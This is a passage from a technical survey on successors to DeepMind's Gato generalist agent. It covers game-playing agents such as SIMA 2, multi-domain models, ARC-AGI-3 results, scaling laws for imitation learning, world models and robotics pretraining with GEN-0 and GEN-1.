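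Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes the two models as each having "a specialist role" while operating as one system. In the single-policy approach, by contrast, the same weights would plan the job, talk to the workers and move every finger. But the action model keeps a good part of Gato's idea. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents it as one model for robots of any shape, from arms on a table to full humanoids. It works with more robot bodies than Gato did, and a different network handles the conversation.

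## Can one agent now play unfamiliar games and operate computers?

Most of the tasks Gato learned were games or simulations. Its worst failure to transfer skill to a new task came in the Atari game Boxing, which was held out of training. Networks that had trained on dozens of other games learned Boxing more slowly than one that started from random weights. DeepMind kept building game-playing agents after Gato, but it stopped training them to copy programs designed to score highly. Its next generalist agent copied people who were carrying out instructions.

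### SIMA and recordings of people

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, which plays 3D games such as No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. In every game, it receives the screen image and an instruction, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements. The commercial games keep running while SIMA chooses its next action, whereas many research simulators wait. To make up for this delay, the researchers trained SIMA to predict actions for a moment slightly later than the image it had just received.

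SIMA learned by behaviour cloning, as Gato had. In some of the recordings it learned from, one person told another what to do, and in others a player described their own actions afterwards. Most instructions take less than about ten seconds to carry out. SIMA processes images with two pretrained networks, one trained to match pictures with text and the other to predict video, but the part that processes instructions was trained from scratch. In its use of pretraining, SIMA falls between Gato and a vision-language-action model.

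A network trained this way can ignore the instruction and do whatever people usually do in that spot. DeepMind countered this by running the network with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference:

π′ = π(image, instruction) + λ · (π(image, instruction) − π(image))

Here π is the score the network gives each action before the scores become probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the effect. If the instruction raises the score for turning left from 2 to 3 and λ is 1, the final score is 4.

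On average, SIMA did 67% better than agents each trained on a single environment, and it beat them in all seven environments the researchers measured. Gato had done worse than a copy trained only on Atari, but the 3D games share a viewpoint, controls and basic skills such as walking towards things, much like the 3D worlds on which *IMPALA*'s shared network had done well.

The researchers also trained agents with one environment left out each time. These agents could still perform general skills in the missing environment, such as walking down a hill, but not skills specific to it. In Goat Simulator 3, which the pretrained image networks had not been trained on either, the agent trained without the game did about as well as one trained only on it. That is a better result than Gato's on Boxing, but the single-game agent was a weak baseline because DeepMind had little data for the game.

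SIMA still performed far below human players. On a set of No Man's Sky tasks, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for an agent that received no instructions.

### SIMA 2, built on Gemini

In November 2025 DeepMind replaced most of this design with a language model. The SIMA Team's report *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that starts as Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and a program converts the text into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. It can also write reasoning and conversation in the same stream of text. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one and walked there.

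DeepMind trained the agent on recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its existing abilities. People don't narrate their reasoning while they play, so DeepMind used a larger Gemini model to add plausible reasoning and dialogue to a small set of recordings. It then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

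SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. These scores are averages over games the agents had trained on. The time limits, some as short as three seconds, also lowered the human players' scores. The first SIMA scored lower in these tests than in its own paper partly because, as Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025) notes, the new tests are much harder.

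SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and new kinds of training data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to Gemini. Gemini also needed training on gameplay, because web data evidently doesn't teach a model to steer a character with a mouse. Without that training, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even after the team had worked hard on the prompts.

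Learning to play also weakened some of the model's other abilities. Compared with the original Gemini model, its score fell by 8% on a programming test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but the drop in the science score seems larger than that. SIMA 2 could still hold a conversation and follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its gameplay training used only English instructions.

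### Games that SIMA 2 had never played

DeepMind kept two games out of SIMA 2's training: ASKA, a Viking survival game released in June 2024, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. In each, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. In MineDojo, the first SIMA could do only two kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50. ASKA is the better test of an unfamiliar game because Gemini had already learned Minecraft's vocabulary from the many web pages about it.

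The team also recruited people who had played other video games but never these two. On their first attempts, these players succeeded in about 19% of a sample of MineDojo tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a person playing the game for the first time. However, after two or three tasks the players had learned the controls and the layout and were no longer beginners. SIMA 2 can't build up experience in that way during play, because DeepMind kept its memory short so that it could respond quickly.

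It can learn a new game through further training on its own attempts, without human recordings:

1. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that seems achievable.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the loop starts again.

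SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list in ASKA. After several rounds of training it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds because a Gemini model both supplied the training reward and scored the final test, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly.

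A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The team let Gemini choose the practice tasks, then had a person instruct the trained agent as it worked through the game's sequence of inventions. This agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Gato had no comparable way to learn a game without an expert to copy.

### Gato's range, rebuilt from a pretrained model

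SIMA 2 covers only 3D games. The closest match to Gato's whole range is the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), which researchers at Apple and Georgia Tech presented in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024). This single model controls simulated robot arms, moves a robot through houses, plays video games and operates phone apps. It started as LLaVA-OneVision, an open model pretrained on text, images and video.

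GEA writes button presses as words, such as "right", much as Vinyals had suggested for a successor to Gato. Robot commands are harder to put into words, so the researchers padded any robot's command to 21 numbers and trained a small separate network to compress it into two tokens, where Gato would have needed one for every joint. The first token identifies one of 512 rough approximations and the second identifies one of 512 corrections, which makes 262,144 combinations.

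Training had two stages. In the first, GEA copied 2.2 million successful recordings from people, scripts and specialised agents, which took about two days on 64 graphics processors. In the second, it practised by reinforcement learning in three of its domains while it continued to copy recordings from all of them:

L = Σ L_practice + 0.1 · Σ L_copying

The first sum covers the three practice domains, and the second covers every domain. The copying term discourages the model from forgetting skills it isn't practising. The researchers also rescaled the returns with PopArt, the method Hessel and colleagues had used on Atari.

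| Test | New at test time | GEA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a named object (Habitat) | House | 82.5% | 81.0%, specialist with exact positions |
| Tabletop robot tasks (CALVIN) | Instructions, background | 90.0% | 92.2%, specialist with depth cameras |
| Meta-World | Object positions | 94.7% | 87.0%, Gato |
| BabyAI | Instructions, grid | 91.1% | 93.2%, Gato |
| Precise manipulation (ManiSkill) | Object positions | 13.6% | 47.8%, specialists with reinforcement learning |
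| Procgen, 16 video games | Backgrounds | 44.0% | 25%, specialist |
| Atari, 44 games | Nothing | 32.7% | 31%, Gato |
| Phone apps (AndroidControl) | Instructions | 57.3% | 45%, GPT-4o |

The first result is the most impressive. Using only a camera, GEA picked up the right object in 83% of attempts in houses it had never seen. It slightly outperformed the agent it had learned from, even though the simulator gave that agent the object's exact position.

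GEA's scores are only roughly comparable with Gato's. GEA's Meta-World figure is a success rate, while Gato's is a percentage of its experts' score. On Atari, Szot and colleagues defined 100% as the level of a human player, whereas DeepMind defined it as the level of Gato's experts, which beat the average human on most games. By Gato's measure, GEA would probably score lower than 32.7%, so two years of better pretrained models had brought no visible progress on Atari. Multi-Game Decision Transformers, which were trained only on Atari, scored 85% in this comparison.

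The phone result also needs careful interpretation because the test checks each step against a recording. If mistakes were independent, an agent that gets 57% of steps right would finish a five-step job only about 6% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and large language models that operate computers through screenshots and clicks have improved greatly since.

### What helped GEA

The practice stage raised GEA's success on the picking task from 60.5% to 82.5%, and on a household planning task from 15.5% to 50.0%. When the researchers instead collected 10,000 attempts by a smaller model and trained it on the successful ones, that model got worse at picking. They think that expert recordings contain too few examples of recovering from mistakes, a problem Gato had too.

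But practice in some domains lowered GEA's score in another. Its Atari score fell from 40.3% to 32.7% during the second stage, even though the model was practising other video games. The average over all the domains without practice rose by a point, so it doesn't show this loss.

To find out what the pretrained model contributed, the researchers trained a 500-million-parameter version with different parts of it left at random weights:

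| Starting point | Picking | CALVIN | Procgen | Phone apps | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything pretrained | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| Only the image network | 34.5 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| Only the language model | 9.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 49.4 |
| Nothing | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

Pretrained vision mattered more than pretrained language. A language model attached to an untrained image network was almost useless for picking things up, presumably because it couldn't identify what was in front of the robot. Once the image network was pretrained, adding the language model helped a great deal on everything except the Procgen video games, which seem to depend almost entirely on vision. Among larger models of about 7 billion parameters, the choice of pretrained model made hardly any difference, which fits the finding in *VLM4VLA* that a better vision-language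 model doesn't reliably make a better robot controller.

Szot and colleagues also compared training on all domains together with training on one at a time. The mixture scored higher on all five tests, by 12.5 points on CALVIN and by 0.8 to 2.6 points on the others. Repeating the training with different random seeds moved scores by a similar amount on most of the tests, so only the CALVIN gain is clearly real. CALVIN also had the most to gain, because the mixture contained plenty of other data from robot arms. When the researchers trained on two domains at a time, scores on picking and BabyAI both fell with several partner domains.

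The Meta-World, BabyAI and video game tests all used variations of tasks GEA had trained on. The researchers say it can't control an arbitrary body or act in an arbitrary environment without training. So although GEA is broader than Gato, these results don't answer the question that Boxing raised.

### Screens and robots in conflict

In *OmniActor*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result from mixing data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to operate phone apps and a simulated robot arm, and compared several ways of sharing its weights. The table gives success rates in per cent.

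| Training | Robot arm | Phone, each step described | Phone, goal only | Several apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, one for each kind of data | 63.4 | 89.4 | 73.8 | 63.0 |
| One model, all weights shared | 50.5 | 85.3 | 64.7 | 60.8 |
| Nearly all weights separate | 59.5 | 86.3 | 75.4 | 63.9 |
| First eight layers shared, the rest separate | 69.5 | 86.4 | 77.5 | 66.0 |

Sharing every weight, as Gato did, lowered all four scores. To find the cause, the researchers measured how each kind of data changed the weights in each layer. If d₁ is the change from screen data and d₂ the change from robot data, their similarity is

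cos(d₁, d₂) = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖)

A value near 1 means that both kinds of data push the weights in the same direction. The similarity was much higher in the early layers than in the later ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early layers interpret the image and the instruction, which helps with both jobs, while the later layers prepare actions as different as tapping a screen and turning a wrist. They therefore shared the first eight layers and gave each job its own copy of the rest. This version outperformed the separate models on every test except the phone tasks in which each step was described.

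Gato's mediocre Atari play could have had a similar cause, though nobody has measured this in Gato. OmniActor's fix also gives up part of the original idea of one network for every task, because it requires identifying in advance whether the task involves a screen or a robot, and then uses a different set of weights for each in most of the computation.

It isn't clear why full sharing hurt here and not in GEA. GEA learned from many kinds of robot and compressed their commands with a trained network, whereas Yang and colleagues used a single robot dataset and sorted the numbers into equal bins, as Gato had. Either difference could matter, but neither team tested them separately.

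### Puzzle games without instructions

The most direct test of unfamiliar games came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that the foundation's own studio invented for the purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what the keys do and guess what counts as winning.

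The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The foundation has made 25 games public and keeps the other 110 private. It made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten solved every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

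The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For one level it is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human took and a is the number the AI took, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count for more. Reasoning between moves costs nothing.

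In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard set-up (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). He also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

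A model can score 79% without failing any games. If it finished every level with 12.5% more actions than the human, it would score 79%, because (1/1.125)² is 0.79. A model that played most levels perfectly and left a few unfinished could get the same score.

The software company MindStudio attributes most of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores to memory. The adapted set-up carries the model's private reasoning over from one turn to the next and shortens long histories differently. In the standard set-up, the prompt tells the model that its written reply will carry over, so it has to put anything worth remembering there. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact algebraic notation of its own, and built tools for itself.

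The foundation distrusts special set-ups, with some reason. In early trials, a set-up designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. But better memory contains no hints about any particular game, so the 100% seems a fair measure of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do when it retains its earlier reasoning.

Practice on similar games may explain some of the rise. The foundation believes that such practice raised scores on its two earlier tests, since a developer can have a model generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. It found that Gemini 3 used the earlier tests' numbering of colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. But the private games differ from one another and from the public ones, so even a practised model has to work out the rules of each new game as it plays.

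### Games that don't wait

Compared with Boxing, these results are a large advance in learning something new. Gato needed demonstrations and fine-tuning for each new game. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 received no demonstrations, and their weights didn't change while they played. They learned each game within the context window, which DeepMind had hoped Gato would do.

They did so in games chosen to reward thought over reflexes. Nothing moves until the player acts, and a level often takes a few dozen actions or fewer. A two-minute round of Boxing takes up to about 1,800 actions at the usual research setting of 15 a second. The Atari simulator also waits for each action, so a slow model could play Boxing in principle, but it would have to track two moving fighters through far more decisions. The puzzle games also have much simpler pictures, with 4,096 cells compared with more than 900,000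 pixels in each frame that SIMA 2 receives.

NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, calling real-time play from images alone "hard mode". SIMA 2 plays that way, and combat is among its weakest skills. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, means creeping up from downwind, striking quickly and giving chase if the animal bolts. DeepMind built SIMA 2 on a small model because a larger one would respond too slowly, which is also why it kept Gato small. A larger Gemini model can watch the game and send SIMA 2 occasional instructions, which improves its planning but not its reaction speed.

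In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) described DeepMind's partnership with the makers of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one continuous world since 2003, in *From Atari to EVE Online*. They gave no new success rates for SIMA 2. They wrote that an agent in EVE Online would need to learn new skills without losing old ones, remember far more than a context window holds, plan over months, and deal with other players. The work begins in an offline copy of the game.

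## Why did language pretraining carry further than training on actions?

Systems that began as language models now complete freelance projects and work out unfamiliar puzzle games, and no agent trained mainly on recorded actions comes close. There are five plausible explanations, and more than one can be true: data was easier to get for language models, text contains more useful information than joint movements do, copying experts limited Gato to what they could do, the need to control a robot and the short context window kept Gato small, and nobody paid for a larger version. Researchers have tested the explanations about content and copying fairly directly, those about data availability and size only in part, and the one about funding not at all.

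### Recordings and the web

Most of Gato's recordings had first required an expert agent, and Reed and colleagues acknowledged that control tasks had no source of data comparable to the web. They expected the gap to narrow. Online games and self-driving car projects were already recording what people did, and YouTube and Twitch had vast amounts of video, though it lacked the button presses. They also noted that a trained expert agent can produce as much clean data as anyone wants, while web data is notoriously poor in quality.

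The amount of control data wasn't the main problem. Gato's control recordings came to 1.5 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 1.4 trillion tokens of text used to train Chinchilla (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). Gato's training run had room for only about 450 billion control tokens, so at least two thirds of the recordings went unused.

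Variety was much scarcer, and experiments with robots suggest that it matters more. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) trained robots to pour water and to place a computer mouse on its mat, using demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers in up to 32 environments and with up to 32 objects. The robots' scores in new places and with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects, so each doubling had a similar proportional effect. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for the robots to succeed about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

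By that standard, a trillion tokens from a few hundred simulated tasks is a narrow collection, far narrower than the web. But each robot in that experiment learned a single task. The researchers did not study generalisation to new tasks, which they thought would take data from thousands of tasks.

Action data can also be collected without training an expert. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) used about 75,000 hours (8.6 years) of ordinary people's play, with their controller inputs, from the online game Bleeding Edge. But all of it came from one game with seven maps. Action data therefore does seem scarce, in the sense that it covers too few different situations and goals. The RT-2 experiments fit this explanation, since pretraining helped most with things missing from the robot recordings. But the experiments can't show whether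 the web helped because it was large and varied or because of what it contained.

### What actions leave out

A recorded action shows what somebody did but rarely why. In an example from Pearce and colleagues, a player who keeps going straight could be escaping an enemy, chasing one or heading for a checkpoint. The correct output is the same in all three cases, so a network that learns to predict it may learn little about the difference. A written account of the game would probably mention the enemy. Text also describes jobs the network has never done, such as changing a tyre, including the order of the steps and what can go wrong.

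Some evidence for this predated Gato. Reed and colleagues cited a controller that generalised better to new tasks in BabyAI and a simulated household when it was built around a pretrained language model.

Actions also make up very little of a recording. In one set-up that Pearce and colleagues tested, each timestep had 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens. Training a network to predict the images let it learn from 97% of the tokens, while training it to predict only the actions let it learn from about 3%, much like Gato on the stacking robot.

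To measure the effect on scaling, they used the same kind of formula as Hoffmann and colleagues:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

C is the computation available, N is the best number of parameters for that budget, and D is the best number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained over 400 language models and found that a and b were both about 0.5, so a larger budget should go equally into a bigger network and more data. The results for Bleeding Edge depended on what the network predicted and on how it received images:

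| Network predicts | Form of each image | Parameters (a) | Data (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Next image | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Action | 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Action | One list of numbers | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The third row is the closest to Gato's design. Its values had to be fitted less directly because those networks were still improving when the experiment ended. With this design, most of any extra computation should go into training on more data.

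Pearce and colleagues then reproduced the effect with tiny language models trained on Shakespeare. When the models learned from every character, a was 0.63. To imitate the rare and vague signal that actions provide, the researchers then let the models learn from only one character in 16, and replaced that character with one of two arbitrary classes. With this change, a fell to 0.15. Text stripped down in this way scales like recorded actions, which is good evidence that the kind of training signal matters, separately from the subject matter.

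Other results limit how much of the advantage can be credited to language itself. In the Generalist Embodied Agent, pretrained vision mattered more than pretrained language. In the experiments with hand-held grippers, the best image network had learned from images alone and beat one trained to match images with captions. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent trained only to copy recordings scored 7,784, while the best earlier agent of that kind scored 4,504 despite starting from a pretrained language model. The newer agent had far more recordings of the game. A network with enough data about one game evidently doesn't need pretraining on text, which helps most when the task is new.

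### The limits of copying

The NetHack agent comes from Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), which is also the clearest test of how far copying can go. They trained experts for eight Atari games, recorded about a billion samples from each, and trained networks with between 1,000 and 5 million parameters to copy the experts. Scores rose predictably with computation until they levelled off at the expert's average, and raising that limit would have taken a better expert rather than more computation.

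In NetHack, the copies didn't get even that far. Their scores levelled off well below those of their expert, a hand-written program that scored about 17,000, while people averaged about 127,000. Tuyls and colleagues suspected that the program kept track of events and details that the network couldn't see. Another team's agent, which first copied recordings and then trained with reinforcement learning, reached 10,588.

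Copying has a further weakness, which Reed and colleagues called self-delusion. If two tasks look identical at the start, Gato may sample an action that belongs to the wrong one, and that action becomes part of its context. In the training data, actions in the context always came from an expert who knew the task, so Gato treats its own mistake as evidence about what it should be doing. The demonstration in the prompt was meant to prevent this by making the task clear.

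These limits are real, but they don't explain Gato's results very well. On Atari, Gato fell well short even of the specialist that copied the same recordings. Multi-Game Decision Transformers had, on average, outperformed the play in their recordings without any practice. Language models also start out by copying.

Language models went further partly because developers added reinforcement learning, which DeepMind could also have added to Gato. Language pretraining does make reinforcement learning easier, because the model must sometimes succeed at a new task to learn from practice, and it is more likely to do so if it understands a written description of the task than if it has only seen joint angles. The limits of copying therefore explain why an agent needs practice to surpass its teachers, but they are a weaker explanation for why it should begin with text.

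### The robot's deadline and the short memory

Gato may have been too small even for robotics. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the robotics company Generalist in November 2025, describes models of several sizes trained on an enormous collection of manipulation data. The models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept learning. Gato, with 1.18 billion, was about the size of the models that stalled. But it had only about 87 hours of recordings from a real robot, which may have been too little data for its size to limit its stacking.

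Memory probably mattered more in some tasks than others. Tuyls and colleagues found that copies of the NetHack program improved considerably as the context window grew to 4,096, and only slightly after that. Atari games need much less history because the screen shows nearly everything relevant. With the stacking robot, Gato could look back seven timesteps.

Gato was also small for the amount of data it was trained on, by the standards of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one or two training tokens per parameter, far below the recommended 20. Gato had about 440. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would have suited a network of roughly 5.6 billion parameters trained on 110 billion tokens, which would have been much too slow for the robot. However, the recommendation comes from work on text, and Pearce and colleagues found that much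 smaller networks were best for copying actions from tokenised images. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the best size was 11 million parameters for predicting actions and 110 million for predicting images. Gato may therefore have been closer to the right size for its method than the comparison with language models suggests.

The need to control a robot in real time also can't explain why nobody built a larger agent without the robot, or ran one in a data centre as Google later did with RT-2. And a larger network helps little without suitable data. In the RT-2 experiments, large networks were usable only after pretraining on web data, so the explanation based on size depends heavily on the one based on data.

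### A recipe that nobody scaled up

The remaining possibility is that Gato's method would have worked with as much computation as language models receive. Gato's training took about 3.7 × 10²¹ operations, counting six per parameter per token. For PaLM, the same rule gives 6 × 5.4 × 10¹¹ × 7.8 × 10¹¹, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴, which agrees with the figure in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The figures below for two versions of GPT-3 also come from that paper.

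| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Relative to Gato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, a small version | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.6 |
| Gato | 1.18 billion | 524 billion | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 85 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 160 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 680 |

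The difference is even larger for text. Gato trained on about 35 billion tokens of plain text, a fortieth of Chinchilla's total. This took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train the smallest GPT-3, which had 125 million parameters. Nobody would have expected that model to hold a sensible conversation, so Gato's poor chat is very weak evidence about whether training on actions interferes with language.

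Language models of Gato's scale didn't look promising either. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla experiments, trained with more than twice Gato's computation, did no better than chance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5%, so the smaller model's score greatly understated what the method could achieve.

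This is why Reed and colleagues' original claim about scale remains untested. A test would require training a model from scratch on something like Gato's mixture of text, images and actions, with a hundred or more times the computation, and then trying it on held-out tasks. No one has published such a run. The success of today's language models supports scaling in general, but they learned mostly from text and other web data, and developers added action later. Neither their success nor the lack of a large Gato settles whether the prediction about Gato's recipe was right.

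The comparison with small language models is limited, however. Their predictions of the correct text improved steadily even while their answers were still at chance, so researchers had a trend to follow. Gato showed a similar trend on familiar tasks, based on three model sizes. It showed no such trend on unfamiliar games, and its result on Boxing was evidence against one.

A large Gato would also have needed a lot of data. If Gato's balance of network size and data was right for its computing budget, and if the scaling that Pearce and colleagues measured for its kind of design applies, then PaLM's computation would suit a network only about 8 times as large (about 9.5 billion parameters) trained on 84 times as many tokens (about 44 trillion). At some 11 million tokens an hour, the stacking robot would need about four million hours to record that much. This estimate is rough because it applies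 a result from one game to very different tasks, but it suggests that money for processors wouldn't have been enough. A design that turns each image into one list of numbers, as Jack of All Trades did, would probably need far less new data and a larger network.

The reason the larger run didn't happen is harder to establish. Google had already paid for PaLM before DeepMind announced Gato. Gato's method may have lacked results because laboratories put their money and staff into language models, or laboratories may have chosen language models because they had seen how little transfer Gato showed. DeepMind does not seem to have given a public account that would settle the question.

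### Learning from experience and from predicted worlds

Some researchers think that the language-first route will also reach a limit. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton argued this in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predicted that agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards that measure real effects in the world. They argued that people who judge an agent's answers can't reward an idea they don't yet appreciate. Their main example was AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, which started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated some 100 million more through practice.

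This criticism applies to Gato as much as to language models, because both learned by copying. Defenders of language pretraining can reply that AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and that practice after pretraining is now normal. The two sides disagree mainly about whether training on human data will remain a necessary first stage. AlphaProof had a program that could check every proof, and few tasks outside mathematics and coding can be checked as reliably.

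LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed predicting a compact summary of the future, so that the network doesn't have to predict details such as the movement of every leaf. To act, the system predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the action whose result is closest to the goal. Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it could pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, although the tasks were short and few jobs can be specified with a picture.

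Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows how closely world models and policies are related. If h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, a its next action and o the observation that follows, then

p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) · p(o | h, a) = p(o | h) · p(a | h, o)

From its control data, Gato learned only a policy, p(a | h), which gives the probability of each action a given the history h. A network can also learn p(o | h, a), which predicts the observation o that follows an action, and p(a | h, o), which infers the action that led to an observation. A fourth term, p(o | h), predicts the next observation without using the action, so a network can learn it from ordinary video. A network that learns all four can use YouTube as well as robot recordings, which would relieve the shortage of data that limited Gato.

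Pearce and colleagues' results give this approach some support. Networks that predicted images from the game Bleeding Edge scaled much as language models do, and a formula fitted to smaller runs correctly predicted the best network size and amount of data for a run with 894 million parameters. But the researchers measured prediction error and didn't test whether the networks could play the game.

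Zhu's paper also contains the best defense of language models, which is that text is full of events, actions and consequences. To continue "she let go of the glass, and", a model has to predict a result, and to continue "the glass was broken because", it has to infer a cause. Predicting the next word can therefore teach a model something about all the terms in the formula, though probably much less about how hard to grip the glass.

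World models could also give agents practice. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi) presented a model that generates an interactive world, with sound, while the user moves through it. If agents could learn in such worlds, nobody would have to build a simulation for each new task. This is still mostly a hope, and Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists training agents such as SIMA among future applications. The Decoder reported that DeepMind had tested SIMA in the previous version, Genie 3, which responded to the agent's actions without having information about its goals.

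Genie 4 supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, and objects can change or drift. A minute is long enough to practise picking up a cup, but an agent trained with drifting cups may learn the wrong things about how real ones behave. So far, Genie 4 is more an addition to the language-first route than an alternative to it, because it relies on Gemini models to plan events and keep its worlds coherent. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon wrote the steps of a task as captions, and Genie 4 generated the scene to match.

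### Training on physical data first

Generalist has come closest to testing whether training on actions scales. GEN-0 learned from 270,000 hours of manipulation in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, about 3,000 times as much as Gato had from its real robot. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It reported that error on a new task, after fine-tuning, follows

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

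where D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. If α were 0.2, ten times as much data would cut the error by 37%. More pretraining data helped on all 16 sets of tasks that Generalist measured, from building with Lego to packing fast food, and it also raised success rates on real robots. The company found that quality and variety mattered more than volume, as the experiments with hand-held grippers had suggested.

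In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which it had pretrained from scratch on half a million hours of recordings, none of them from robots. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes how people wore pincers that recorded their movements and what they saw as they worked. GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data for each task to adapt to both the robot's body and the job.

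| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and for π0, which started from a vision-language model. Generalist chose these tasks, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on everything it has tried. The improvement over GEN-0 came partly from reinforcement learning and better software. Even so, the results are strong evidence that experience of many physical tasks makes new ones much easier to learn, which Gato's results could only suggest.

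GEN-1's results support only part of the original idea of one network for every task, because GEN-1 handles objects but doesn't write code or play Atari. Generalist predicts that each new generation will master more complex physical work as the data grows. Someone who favors language pretraining can accept that prediction and still expect a robot to need web knowledge for unfamiliar objects and instructions, as the experiments with π0.5 found. Generalist's published success rates compare physical pretraining with no pretraining. They don't include a version of GEN-1 that started from a vision-language model and then learned from the same half a million hours, so they don't show whether that much physical data makes language pretraining unnecessary or would work even better on top of it.
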